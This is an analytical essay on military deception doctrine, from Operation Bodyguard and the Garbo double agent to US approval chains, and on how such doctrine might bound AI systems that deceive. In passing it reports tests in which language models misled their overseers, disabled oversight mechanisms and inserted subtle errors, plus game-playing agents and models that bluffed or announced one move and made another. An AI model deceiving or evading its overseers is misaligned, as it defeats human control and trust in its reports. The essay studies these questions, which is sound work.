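# Military deception doctrine as a template for bounding deceptive behavior by military AI

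## What is military deception, and when does an AI carry it out?

Military deception is the practice of misleading an enemy's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps one's own side. Modern armed forces have rules for it. Planners write the deception alongside the real operation, a superior has to approve it, the law of war forbids some tricks, and the few officers who know about the deception have to keep it from fooling their own side. These rules developed with human deceivers in mind. An AI system can draft a deception plan, write the false messages, choose when to send them, and sometimes deceive without anyone asking it to. Whether the existing rules can bind such a system depends on what armed forces count as deception and on what it means for a machine to deceive.

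### The aim is an enemy action

United States doctrine is the most fully public, and its central text is the 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a manual for operations that involve more than one service. It defines military deception as actions that deliberately mislead enemy military, paramilitary or extremist decision makers and so cause the enemy to do, or not do, specific things that contribute to the friendly mission. The enemy's actions matter more than his beliefs, so a deception fails if an enemy general believes a false report but does exactly what he would have done anyway. The manual's diagram is captioned "Target must act, not just think." An older Joint Chiefs definition, which appears in *Cover and Deception*, also made the enemy's reaction the purpose of deception.

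Planners write down both a deception goal and a deception objective. The goal is the advantage their own commander wants, such as superior combat power along a chosen line of attack. The objective is what the enemy must do to provide that advantage, such as holding its armored reserve where it cannot reach that line until 36 hours after the attack starts. This kind of objective is useful because someone can check whether it was met, in this case by seeing whether the reserve moved.

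American officers use the phrase "see, think, do" for the steps by which a deception leads to action. The target must see the deceptive event, conclude that it is real, and then act, or hold back, as the deceiver intends. A plan can fail at any of these steps, and a staff assesses each one separately. It is much harder to determine whether a false signal changed the target's mind and then his orders than whether it reached him.

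The deception target is the decision maker with the authority to order the action that the planners want. Radars, satellites and intelligence services are normally conduits rather than targets, meaning that they carry information to the decision maker. A conduit often contains filters, which are people or systems that combine, summarize or slant the information. The deception story is the false account of friendly actions that planners want the target to piece together, and it should read like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. A deception event is one deceptive act at a set time and place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that the target see far more truthful indicators than deceptive ones, so that the story remains believable when the enemy checks it.

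### Operation Bodyguard

Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception to protect the Normandy landings of June 1944, had all of these parts. The London Controlling Section, a secret staff under Colonel John Bevan, began planning it in 1943. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Overlord Cover Plan* (2024) gives two objectives for Hitler's actions. The Allies wanted him to disperse his forces instead of massing them in Normandy, and then to delay his response to the landing because he expected a larger invasion elsewhere. No fewer than 36 subordinate plans served these objectives.

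Some of those plans created threats against Norway, the Balkans, Bordeaux and Marseille, so that German troops had to guard everything at once. American doctrine calls this ambiguity-increasing deception. Fortitude South, the best known of the plans, used the opposite method, ambiguity-decreasing deception, which leaves the enemy "very certain and very wrong". Its planners wanted the German command to be sure that the main invasion would cross the narrowest stretch of the Channel, from Dover to the Pas de Calais.

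The target of Fortitude South was Hitler and his high command, and the action the Allies wanted was for the German 15th Army to stay at the Pas de Calais before, during and after the landings. The story was that the First US Army Group, a largely fictitious force under General George Patton, stood in Kent and Essex ready to sail. Donovan (2002), in *Strategic Deception*, lists the conduits that carried the story to the Germans as their human agents, their radio intercept service and Luftwaffe photography, and argues that the agreement among them made it hard to refute. The Allies built dummy landing craft out of scaffolding tube, wood, canvas and empty barrels for the Luftwaffe to photograph. British and Canadian signallers sent a mass of dummy traffic for the intercept service to pick up, some of it from tunnels under Dover Castle. All of it was in code, and according to English Heritage's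 *D-Day Deception*, the signallers did not know what they were sending.

The agents were in fact working for the British. The most famous was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5, the British Security Service, ran as a double agent under the codename Garbo. The Germans thought he was their own spy in Britain. Pujol and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, Garbo and his German controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages from January 1944 to D-Day, and Madrid relayed them to Berlin.

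Garbo's message of 9 June, three days after the landings, is a deception event in the strict sense. He reported that Patton's army group had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion. The German high command had authorized sending the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy the day before. According to an extract by the archivist Mark Dunton in Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), the report reached Hitler and the Germans then halted the move. Two armored and 19 infantry divisions stayed in the Pas de Calais through July and August, according to MI5. The Allies could follow the Germans' thinking because codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German messages about the planted reports.

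It is less certain how much of this the deception caused. A HistoryNet column reports the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier's argument that Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the 15th Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time anyway, and that the Germans had expected Calais from the start. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021), by contrast, reports that by early April 1944 Hitler believed the attack would come at Normandy. But it also reports that double agents and bureaucratic rivalry had inflated the German count of Allied divisions to between 75 and 90, which led Hitler to expect a diversionary attack first and the main one afterwards. These findings are compatible, because a commander who guesses the right beach but thinks the landing there is a diversion still holds back his reserve, which is what mattered to the planners.

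The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) concludes from the case that it is generally easier to keep a target in a belief he already holds than to persuade him of a new one. American planners call this Magruder's principle, after a Civil War general who encouraged his opponent to keep overestimating the force facing him.

### Tactics, and what falls outside the definition

Four tactics recur in the American manuals (the joint manual's word for them is "techniques"):

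- A feint is an attack that makes real contact with the enemy, in order to mislead him about the place or time of the main attack.
- A demonstration is a show of force without contact, in an area where the commander does not seek a decision.
- A ruse, in the planners' narrow sense, exposes false information to the enemy's intelligence collection. Lawyers use the word for any deception that the law of war permits, feints and decoys included, and that wider sense is the more common one.
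- A display simulates or disguises troops, equipment or activity, as the dummy landing craft did.

Secrecy differs from deception, although the two nearly always go together. Operations security, the military term for secrecy, denies the enemy true information so that he cannot reach a sound judgment, while deception uses wrong information to lead him to a judgment and make him act on it. Camouflage is a form of secrecy because it makes a real tank hard to see, but a decoy is deception because it shows the enemy a tank that is not there. Propaganda, or "military information support operations" in American usage, tries to sway the emotions and reasoning of whole foreign audiences. It is generally truthful because the people who run it need audiences to believe them next time, whereas a deception only has to convince its target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state openly that no law or policy requires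 propaganda to be truthful.

American doctrine also recognizes "deception in support of operations security", which feeds false or confusing indicators to foreign intelligence services to make friendly forces' intentions harder to read. This is deception in the everyday sense, and it has its own approval process, but it does not meet the definition at the start of the manual because, as the U.S. Army concedes, it does not aim at any specific enemy action.

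### What it means for a machine to deceive

Computer scientists cannot assume, as officers who write deception manuals can, that the deceiver is a person with intentions and beliefs about what is true. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that psychologists broadly define deception as fostering or maintaining false belief, and that computer science had to widen the term to include machines that have no beliefs as such. No standard definition has replaced the psychologists' one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

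The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids the question of machine minds. It is functional: it refers only to what a system does, and to what it would do if circumstances were different. In the form that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

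1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

"Agent", "believes" and "intends" are all defined by behavior. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome makes its policy worth choosing, so that it would not mind switching to an alternative policy if the outcome were guaranteed.

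Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits that player only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and to retreat if weak. Suppose the other player attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by bluffing that it is strong, so it always defends. The other player never attacks, because a signaller that defends is strong nine times in ten.

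When the signaller is weak, all the conditions hold. The other player acts as though it had seen a strong opponent, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it has a false belief. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend either way. It defends to influence the other player, since it would retreat and collect 3 points if the other player were certain never to attack. Agents trained to play this game without a safeguard learned to bluff, although they were rewarded for not being attacked rather than for bluffing itself.

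Under this definition, the people who field a painted wooden tank are the deceivers, not the tank itself. The tank may well give an enemy pilot a false belief, but it has no policy and does not adapt to anything.

A scripted jammer is a harder case. Suppose it picks up an enemy radar pulse and sends back an altered copy, so that the radar operator sees an aircraft where there is none. American doctrine counts this as electromagnetic deception, and the operator may act on what he sees. But the jammer does not choose its signals for their effect, so it has no intent in the functional sense. If the enemy learned to ignore the false echoes, the jammer would keep sending them until an engineer rewrote the script. Similarly, the signallers under Dover Castle sent false messages that other people had chosen for what Hitler would infer from them.

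A learning agent like the one in the war game passes the test, because it would have learned a different policy if the enemy had responded differently. But many such systems stop learning once deployed, and may then repeat a trick as rigidly as the jammer does. They count as agents only if one includes their training, yet the jammer's engineers would also have written a different script for a different enemy. For anyone who wants to control military AI, the important difference is probably that a person adapted the jammer and can say what the trick is for and when to stop it, whereas a training algorithm adapted the learning agent.

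The functional definition otherwise fits the military one well. Both cover the decision that a false belief leads to, as well as the belief itself. The functional definition also does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. This suits military deception, where the best lies consist mostly of true facts. A filter that searched an AI's messages for falsehoods would therefore miss much of its deception.

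The functional definition doesn't cover deception that only creates ambiguity. Liu and colleagues built learning agents that travel toward one destination while choosing steps that leave an observer unsure which of several destinations is the real one. They tested the agents on 69 people who knew that deception was possible. These observers identified the true destination less reliably than they did with an honest agent, though it became clearer as the journey went on. An observer who is merely unsure has no false belief, so under the functional definition he hasn't been deceived. A military planner would call the same behavior ambiguity-increasing deception and want it in the plan. Limits on military AI therefore have to cover confusion as well as false belief.

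### Four degrees of involvement

An AI system can take part in a deception to very different degrees, and the people of 1944 offer a parallel for each.

1. It drafts a plan for people, as Bevan's staff did for their commanders. Officers read the draft, change it and decide.
2. It makes the false material. Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each, and a language model could produce such letters in bulk.
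3. It chooses acts within an approved plan: which false signal to send, when, and to which enemy sensor. A case officer who adjusts a double agent's next message to the enemy's last reply has this kind of latitude.
4. It discovers deception unprompted, because deception happens to serve whatever goal its designers gave it. The bluffing agent in the war game is a miniature example.

In the first two cases, the intention to deceive normally belongs to people, even if the machine devised the entire deception. The functional definition applies to the machine itself once it selects acts for their effect on the enemy. The broader term "AI-generated deception" covers any deceptive act or message that an AI system devised or chose, but not those it only transmitted.

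Pujol is the parallel for unprompted deception. In 1941, before any British service would employ him, he was sending from Lisbon invented reports about Britain to the Germans. According to Thames & Hudson's extract, British codebreakers who read the resulting traffic between Madrid and Berlin were alarmed to find what looked like a German spy in Britain. Pujol was on their side and did not want to mislead them, but he did because nobody in London knew what he was doing.

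A system that deceives its own operators is a separate case, but the functional definition covers it too, because T can be anyone, whether an enemy general or the officer who supervises the machine. Starace and colleagues cite earlier tests in which five language models, none of them built or trained to deceive, engaged in strategic deception that misled the people in charge, including by disabling oversight mechanisms and slipping subtle errors into their work. We cannot tell from the definition whether a system can be skilled at deceiving an enemy and stay honest with its commanders, so this has to be tested by experiment.

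Armed forces use three controls to limit deception by their own personnel. The first is approval, which requires a superior to authorize a plan before it is carried out. The second is legal prohibition, which rules out certain deceptions no matter who approves them. The most important of these is killing or wounding by perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to rely on the protections of the law of war with intent to betray that reliance. The third is deconfliction, which checks planned actions against each other so that they do not interfere with or mislead one's own or allied forces. An AI that drafts plans for a staff does little to weaken these controls, because people still read the plan before anything happens. The controls become harder to apply when the system chooses the acts itself. If it also comes to deceive without being directed to, its superiors may have no plan to approve,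 to submit for legal review, or to check against other operations.

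## What deceptive work do AI systems already do for armed forces?

From what is publicly known, armed forces use AI for deception less than the interest in the subject suggests. The best documented use is making false material. The U.S. Army regiment that plays the enemy in training sends its opponents AI-generated orders and imitated voices. The U.S. Air Force has taken to the Middle East a jammer that may choose its own false signals, though accounts of it differ. AI tools for military planning are still experimental, and their makers do not present them as deception tools. The evidence that AI systems mislead an opponent without being told to comes from games and simulations. Secrecy makes this picture incomplete, since a deception method loses much of its value once the enemy knows about it.

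### Ukraine has many decoys and little known AI deception

One would expect AI deceivers to appear first in Ukraine, because both sides use AI and deceive constantly. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer 2025), a study for the think tank New America, describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, and the speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots then cleared mines, attacked where the Russians did not expect it, and took a trench without a single Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. Machines carried out nearly all of the operation, but the deception was not AI-generated, because the speakers only played back what people had recorded.

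The same is true of most decoys in this war. Ukraine has fielded dummy HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launchers, to draw Russian strikes away from the real ones. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost nightly to overload Ukrainian air defenses. Ukraine's most ambitious recent deception needed no new technology. Before its 2024 offensive into Kursk, Ukraine moved the assault force into the neighboring Sumy region on the pretext of defending it.

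Convincing decoys have become harder to make. Ryan and Singer report that a decoy on its own no longer works in Ukraine. It needs a source of heat, occasional radio transmissions, and tracks leading to and from it, because the enemy will check one sensor against another. Tricks also stop working quickly, and Ukrainian commanders say that drone operations change every two to three weeks. Software could be good at keeping many false signals consistent and changing them often.

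There is no public evidence that AI systems do deceptive work for armed forces yet. Ryan and Singer expect AI to matter a great deal to deception, but they write mostly about its future use. They also reproduce a list of six main military uses of AI in Ukraine, compiled by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The list ranges from navigation without GPS to damage assessment and does not include deception. The Ukrainian and Russian general staffs plan deceptions but do not publish how.

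American units use similar methods. DefenseScoop (2024) described an Army system that records everything a command post emits and rebroadcasts the copy, so that the enemy can't tell which command post is real. According to War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, false command-post emissions were particularly effective at confusing enemy targeting in recent war games. Copying a signal doesn't require AI, and if simple copies still work, armed forces have less reason to use a learning system instead.

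### Drafting plans

AI that helps plan operations is at the testing stage. The U.S. Army took one such tool, COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer), to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. A course of action is a candidate plan for a mission. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the tool as a way for leaders to generate and compare options. American planners write the deception plan alongside the plan for the real operation, so a tool that drafts one could easily draft the other, even though its stated purpose is not specific to deception.

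DISCORD, an effort by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, comes closer. It uses simulation to produce a wide range of good tactics instead of a single best one, so that adversaries cannot accurately predict which one a commander will use. The result resembles ambiguity-increasing deception, though it isn't deception in the full sense, because a commander can be unpredictable without sending the enemy any false signal.

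The clearest case of AI drafting deceptions comes from computer security research, not a military program. *SPADE* (2025) tested whether language models could write "deception ploys", meaning traps and false information to mislead an attacker on a computer network. It scored each model's ploys by how closely they matched reference answers. GPT-4o, the best model overall, recovered 90.6% of the reference content, and Llama 3.2, the weakest on this measure, recovered 85.7%. These are high scores for models that are now old, but they don't show whether the ploys would fool a real intruder.

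Even less information is public about other countries. Ryan and Singer cite a March 2025 press report that China's armed forces were exploring uses for the language model DeepSeek-R1, and suggest deception as one possibility. Their account of Israeli military AI covers Habsora, a system that proposes targets for attack. Any officer with access to a capable language model can ask it for a deception plan, and this would leave no public trace.

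### Making false images and voices

The U.S. Army's 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy for units in training. According to *'California jammin'* (2026), it uses generative AI to flood the training area with disinformation. For some of it, the regiment trains a voice model on public video of speeches and ceremonies, then uses the model to give false orders in a visiting commander's voice. The regiment's commander, Colonel Kevin Black, confirmed the use of "AI-generated operational orders" and voice spoofing. The regiment does this only in exercises, against its own army. The false orders meet the strict military definition of deception because an order, unlike a rumor, tells its recipient exactly what to do.

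Researchers have studied AI-generated images more, though there is less confirmed use of them. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defense procurement agency armasuisse, explains how common image generators work. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures step by step, and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it to produce a new picture, guided by a written description. An operator can get a different picture within seconds by changing the description.

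Meier's main military example is a hypothetical one involving HIMARS launchers. A force could publish synthetic pictures of launchers at places where it has none, misleading the enemy about their location and number without building any dummies. Ordinary image generators tend to make visible errors on such vehicles, such as drawing the wrong number of axles. Methods that also take the outlines of a real vehicle as input make these errors less likely. The example comes from an earlier study of what an adversary might do, and Meier does not report that any army has done it.

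Satellite scenes are the more worrying case, because commanders treat them as evidence. Researchers have generated satellite images of Scotland from OpenStreetMap's public map data. Text2Earth, a 2025 method, can produce scenes for anywhere on the globe and add infrastructure to an existing image. Meier imagines an attacker breaking into a commercial satellite company's supply chain and inserting false images, so that the enemy's own analysts pass on the deception, but this too is only a proposal.

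An army could also flood the public sources that enemy analysts search with AI-generated pictures, either to overload the analysts or to bury a genuine photograph that reveals, say, the position of an air-defense battery. This doesn't require making anyone believe a particular falsehood. Quality control is the obstacle, because software cannot yet reliably judge whether a picture is realistic and fit for its purpose, so a person still has to check.

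In one experiment that Meier cites, people asked to tell synthetic photographs from real ones misjudged 38.7% of them. In another, 1,276 participants did little better than guess. But those participants judged pictures by eye, whereas a military analyst can check a new image against radar satellite data, radio intercepts and earlier photographs. The Ukrainian experience with bare decoys suggests that an image alone will often fail this check.

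NATO's published use is for training. Its Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has a simulator, InfoRange, that imitates the flow of news and social media for exercises and reportedly includes generative AI. Deepfakes aimed at the public, such as the early Russian video of President Zelensky appearing to surrender, are a separate problem. Meier also found that no armed force had published clear rules of engagement for generative AI by March 2025.

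### Choosing false signals in flight

An American jamming pod called Angry Kitten is the strongest candidate for an AI that selects its own deceptive acts. Like the scripted jammer in the previous section, it sends back altered copies of the enemy's radar pulses, which can hide real targets and create false ones, as Tegler reports in a history of the pod. Engineers first used it to imitate enemy jammers in tests and training.

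The more ambitious goal is "cognitive" electronic warfare, which uses a feedback loop that the scripted jammer lacked. Air Force Times' *Air Force may put Angry Kitten in planes for electronic warfare edge* describes a system that picks a jamming method, analyzes how well it worked, and corrects itself.

It is unclear whether Angry Kitten runs the loop by itself in combat. MilitaryLeak's *F-16CJ Vipers Deploy to Middle East with Angry Kitten Electronic Warfare Pods* (2026) states that the pod uses machine learning to choose jamming or spoofing techniques "without direct human input". The Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*, an official account of an earlier trial, instead emphasizes rapid reprogramming between flights. Both accounts could be true if engineers update the available techniques on the ground and the pod chooses among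 them in the air. But MilitaryLeak is a minor outlet, and the laboratory has more direct knowledge of the pod.

The pod's deployment is better established than its autonomy, which remains unconfirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* reports that an official photograph showed the pod on an F-16 deployed for Operation Epic Fury in March 2026, and that this may have been its first use in combat. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, covers the wider field and describes mostly in the future tense how AI electronic warfare systems will deceive enemy sensors within milliseconds or microseconds.

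### Chinese planners and the enemy's AI

Chinese military writing on AI and deception is mostly about fooling the other side's machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* recounts an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as Red artillery, and seemed to destroy it. Many of the targets were decoy guns and imitated unit signatures, and firing at them revealed Blue's positions. Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. This explanation of Blue's losses comes from the winning commander, who had an incentive to credit his own ruse, and it does not separate the AI's errors from those of the people using it.

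The People's Liberation Army calls this approach "counter-AI warfare". Its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, set out three things to attack in May 2025:

- Data: troops feed junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's systems, or use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and even engine vibration of a different one.
- Algorithms: specialists craft inputs that exploit a model's weak points, so that it misidentifies targets or searches in vain.
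- Computing power: forces strike data centers and links, or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that uses up the enemy's processing capacity.

Much of the first two is deception, while bombing a data center is plainly not. American doctrine would class the enemy's AI as a filter on the way to the real target, a human commander. That description fits less well as commanders rely more on the machine. If an officer fires at whatever the software marks, whoever fools the software has in effect caused the officer's decision.

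Chinese writers want their own forces to resist the same kind of deception. In August 2023 a drone regiment of the Chinese air force added real and fake targets to its drills so that its pilots had to tell them apart. *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders can grow dependent on AI and inherit the biases in its training data. It recommended simulations that include enemy deception, in which officers practice overruling bad advice. Chinese companies already sell equipment for deceiving an enemy, including full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

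Much less public information exists about Chinese AI that devises deceptions. According to Ryan and Singer, Chinese doctrine makes commanders personally responsible for creating deception plans, whereas Western armies leave this to staff officers. Perhaps this makes Chinese commanders slower to delegate the work to software, but secrecy would also explain the lack of information.

### How an AI learns to deceive without being told

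The agent in the previous section's war game learned to bluff although nobody rewarded it for bluffing. A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose an agent attacks a town by one of two roads, and the defender can guard only one. An attack succeeds 80% of the time on the unguarded road and 20% of the time on the guarded one. Before each attack, the agent sends scouts down a road in plain view, and the defender guards whichever road the scouts take.

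The agent is rewarded only for capturing towns, and at first it moves at random. It wins 20% of the time when the scouts and the attack take the same road, and 80% when they take different roads. Reinforcement learning makes the moves that led to a win more likely, so the agent gradually learns to send its scouts down a different road from the attack.

If the defender also learns, it will stop trusting the scouts. Always sending them the wrong way would then reveal the real attack, so the agent's best policy is to send them on a route unrelated to the attack, and it wins half the time. Feints therefore help only while the enemy still trusts the signals. But the agent never has a reason to return to honest signals, which would help only the defender.

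In 2019 DeepMind built AlphaStar, a system that defeated 99.8% of active human players at *StarCraft II*, a computer war game in which players see only part of the map. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, report that it learned to send forces to an area as a distraction when it had no intention of attacking there. A 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, describes this as showing false troop positions. That overstates the deception, because the troops were really there and only the intention they suggested was false. American officers would probably call the move a demonstration rather than a feint, since they use "feint" for a move that makes contact with the enemy.

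AlphaStar is weaker evidence of spontaneous deception than it looks, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate human games, and human players feint. Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding, is better evidence because it learned by playing against itself. Park and colleagues conclude that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win games with a social element. Meta's CICERO, which played the board game *Diplomacy*, misled its allies even though Meta had tried to make it honest.

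### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can learn to bluff without being rewarded for winning a particular game, because their training text includes a great deal about how people bluff. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

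On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chose an action. It picked from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see, and counted an action as matching the signal if their values were within 50 points.

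| Model | Action matched signal | Action more escalatory than signal | Action less escalatory than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The models' stated intentions differed from their actions between a quarter and half of the time. The rules allowed this but included no instruction to deceive. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. It went beyond its signals 70% of the time at middle levels, between 200 and 500 points, and 60% of the time above that. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they rise.

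The models' private reasoning gives some support to this reading. One model wrote that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". This is much closer to an intention to deceive than anything observable in AlphaStar. However, the profile of one of the two national leaders called him cunning and unpredictable, so the models had some prompting.

The percentages are also a poor measure of deception. The 50-point rule is much looser at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A model that announced limited air strikes (60) and then launched all-out conventional war (100) would count as having kept its word, while most single steps between nuclear options are larger than 50 points. If Payne used the same rule for the breakdown by level, the scale accounts for some of Claude's apparent change of character. Accidents also make the count less reliable, since the program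 sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

One passage of Payne's appendix describes the signal as a way to communicate within a turn, but another states that neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. If the second is right, a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the move it announced. It could only affect what the opponent expected later.

One game shows how that might work. GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, and on the eighteenth it signaled a nuclear threat but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would not cross the nuclear threshold and predicted a conventional move. On the next turn GPT-5.2 signaled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's false belief came from the earlier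 gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and its actions. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this or changed its behavior as the deadline approached.

Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, as Payne acknowledges, and newer models may behave differently. The simulation still shows that general-purpose language models will announce one thing and do another when a scenario rewards it. No one proposes to let them decide on nuclear war, but armed forces are already testing them as planning assistants. Such an assistant could put a misleading signal into a draft plan without labeling it as deception, and the officer reading the draft might not notice that the signal needed separate approval.

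## Who approves a military deception, and what exactly do they approve?

An American commander who wants to deceive the enemy has to put the plan in writing, and a more senior authority normally has to review or approve it. The plan identifies the enemy officer to be deceived, what planners want him to do, the false story, and each deceptive act with its time and place. Public manuals describe these contents in detail but include much less about who gives final approval to the largest deceptions, because the instruction that specifies this is not public.

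### The chain of approval

The U.S. Army sorts deceptions into three categories with different approval rules:

| Category | Purpose | Who plans it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military deception in the strict sense | Influence enemy decision makers in support of a campaign or major operation | Combatant commands and joint task forces | The authority named in restricted instructions |
| Tactical deception | Gain a local advantage over the enemy | Joint task forces, the Army's theater headquarters, divisions and below | A commander two echelons higher |
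| Deception in support of operations security | Make friendly intentions harder for foreign intelligence services to read | Any headquarters | A commander two echelons higher |

A combatant command runs all American forces in a region such as Europe, or for a function such as transport. Its deceptions fall under Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3211.01, *Joint Policy for Military Deception*. The title is unclassified, but the public cannot read the text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refer planners to this instruction for the rules on final approval and do not repeat them in their manual. The manual's glossary defines a "deception concept" as the proposal that goes to the Chairman, the most senior American officer, for review as part of the combatant commander's strategic concept. Review is not the same as approval, and the manual does not name the person who gives final approval.

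The headquarters two echelons above a unit approves its tactical deceptions. Suppose a brigade wants to simulate an attack on its left flank. Its deception officer completes the plan, the brigade commander gives tentative approval, and the plan then goes past the division to the corps, which makes the decision. Once the corps approves it, the deception becomes part of the brigade's operation order. The plan must also comply with the Chairman's instruction and any extra conditions that the combatant command sets. A deception in support of operations security must also serve an already approved secrecy plan.

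The Army gives only one reason for requiring approval from two echelons up, which is to synchronize the deception at all levels. A brigade commander may not know that the corps is telling the enemy a different story, or that it needs the enemy to stay calm on the same flank where the brigade wants to alarm him. The corps commander is more likely to know both. The Joint Chiefs add that even a tactical deception can have strategic effects, and their operations staff checks that a deception in one region does not conflict with one in another. The rule also gives the decision to someone who did not think of the idea, which seems a useful safeguard, although the Army does not present it as one.

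### Five planning steps

The Joint Chiefs divide the planning of a joint deception into five steps, which a small group carries out behind access controls.

1. Mission analysis: planners work out whether deception could help and propose a goal and objectives. The commander approves these before the work continues.
2. Concept development: planners identify the target, decide what he would have to believe, and draft a story and some tentative events. They often prepare several concepts to match the options for the real operation.
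3. Concept approval: a restricted group hears the options. The commander chooses a concept that fits the course of action selected for the real operation.
4. Plan development: planners turn the concept into a schedule, assign tasks to units, and decide how the deception will end.
5. Plan review and approval: the finished plan goes through the process in the Chairman's instruction.

The commander makes a decision at the end of the first step, as well as in the third and fifth steps, whose names suggest approval. The first decision may be the most important, because everything that follows serves the objective he approves then.

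A deception concept, like any other military plan, must be adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete, and distinguishable from the alternatives. Planners also watch the staff war-game the real options to see how the enemy would probably react to each one.

The Army has its own, largely similar ten-step process for tactical deceptions. It also forbids commanders to make an operation's success depend on a deception working. An approver can therefore ask what will happen if the enemy ignores the deception story entirely, and the staff should have an answer.

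### What the approver sees

The finished plan is an attachment to the main operation plan. Together with its supporting worksheets, it should let an officer who took no part in the planning understand the following:

- The goal and the objective, such as keeping the enemy's armored reserve away from the main attack.
- The target. For a reserve, this might be the corps commander who controls it.
- The story, and the conduits that will carry it to the target.
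- The event schedule. Each event has its own number, and the schedule records what will happen, when and where, and who controls it.
- The measures of success. A measure of performance shows whether the event took place and the information reached the target. A measure of effectiveness shows whether it is changing what he thinks and does.
- The risk analysis.
- The termination plan, which covers how the deception ends and who can end it.

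The measures limit what planners can propose. The Joint Chiefs want at least one good measure of each kind for every event or series of events, and they consider an event without workable measures unsuitable for further development. For the armored reserve, planners might look for troops improving their defensive positions, which would suggest that they expect to stay. If the reserve's officers start to reconnoiter the roads toward the main attack, the deception is probably failing. Such signs give the commander time to adjust before the enemy's tanks arrive.

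The schedule has to leave time for the enemy's sensors to pick up the event, his analysts to report it, the target to decide, and his troops to carry out the order. Planners work backwards from the moment when the enemy's action would help most. An approver can therefore check from the schedule whether the deception would take effect too late.

### When the enemy believes the story and does the wrong thing

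Operation Camilla, a British deception in East Africa in 1940–41, is a well-known example of a badly framed objective. The British planned to attack Italian-held Eritrea from Sudan, and hoped to draw Italian troops toward British Somaliland by making the Italians expect an attack there instead. The Italians reportedly believed the story but withdrew troops from Somaliland, which left more of them available to defend Eritrea. Dudley Clarke, who planned the deception, is said to have concluded that a planner should decide what he wants the enemy to do, not what he wants him to think. This account may be slightly oversimplified, since the Italians had other reasons to give up an exposed territory.

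If the objective had been "the Italians will expect an attack on Somaliland", Camilla would have counted as a success. An objective such as "the Italians will move troops from Eritrea to Somaliland" would have forced the planners to ask why an Italian commander who expected to lose Somaliland would send more men there.

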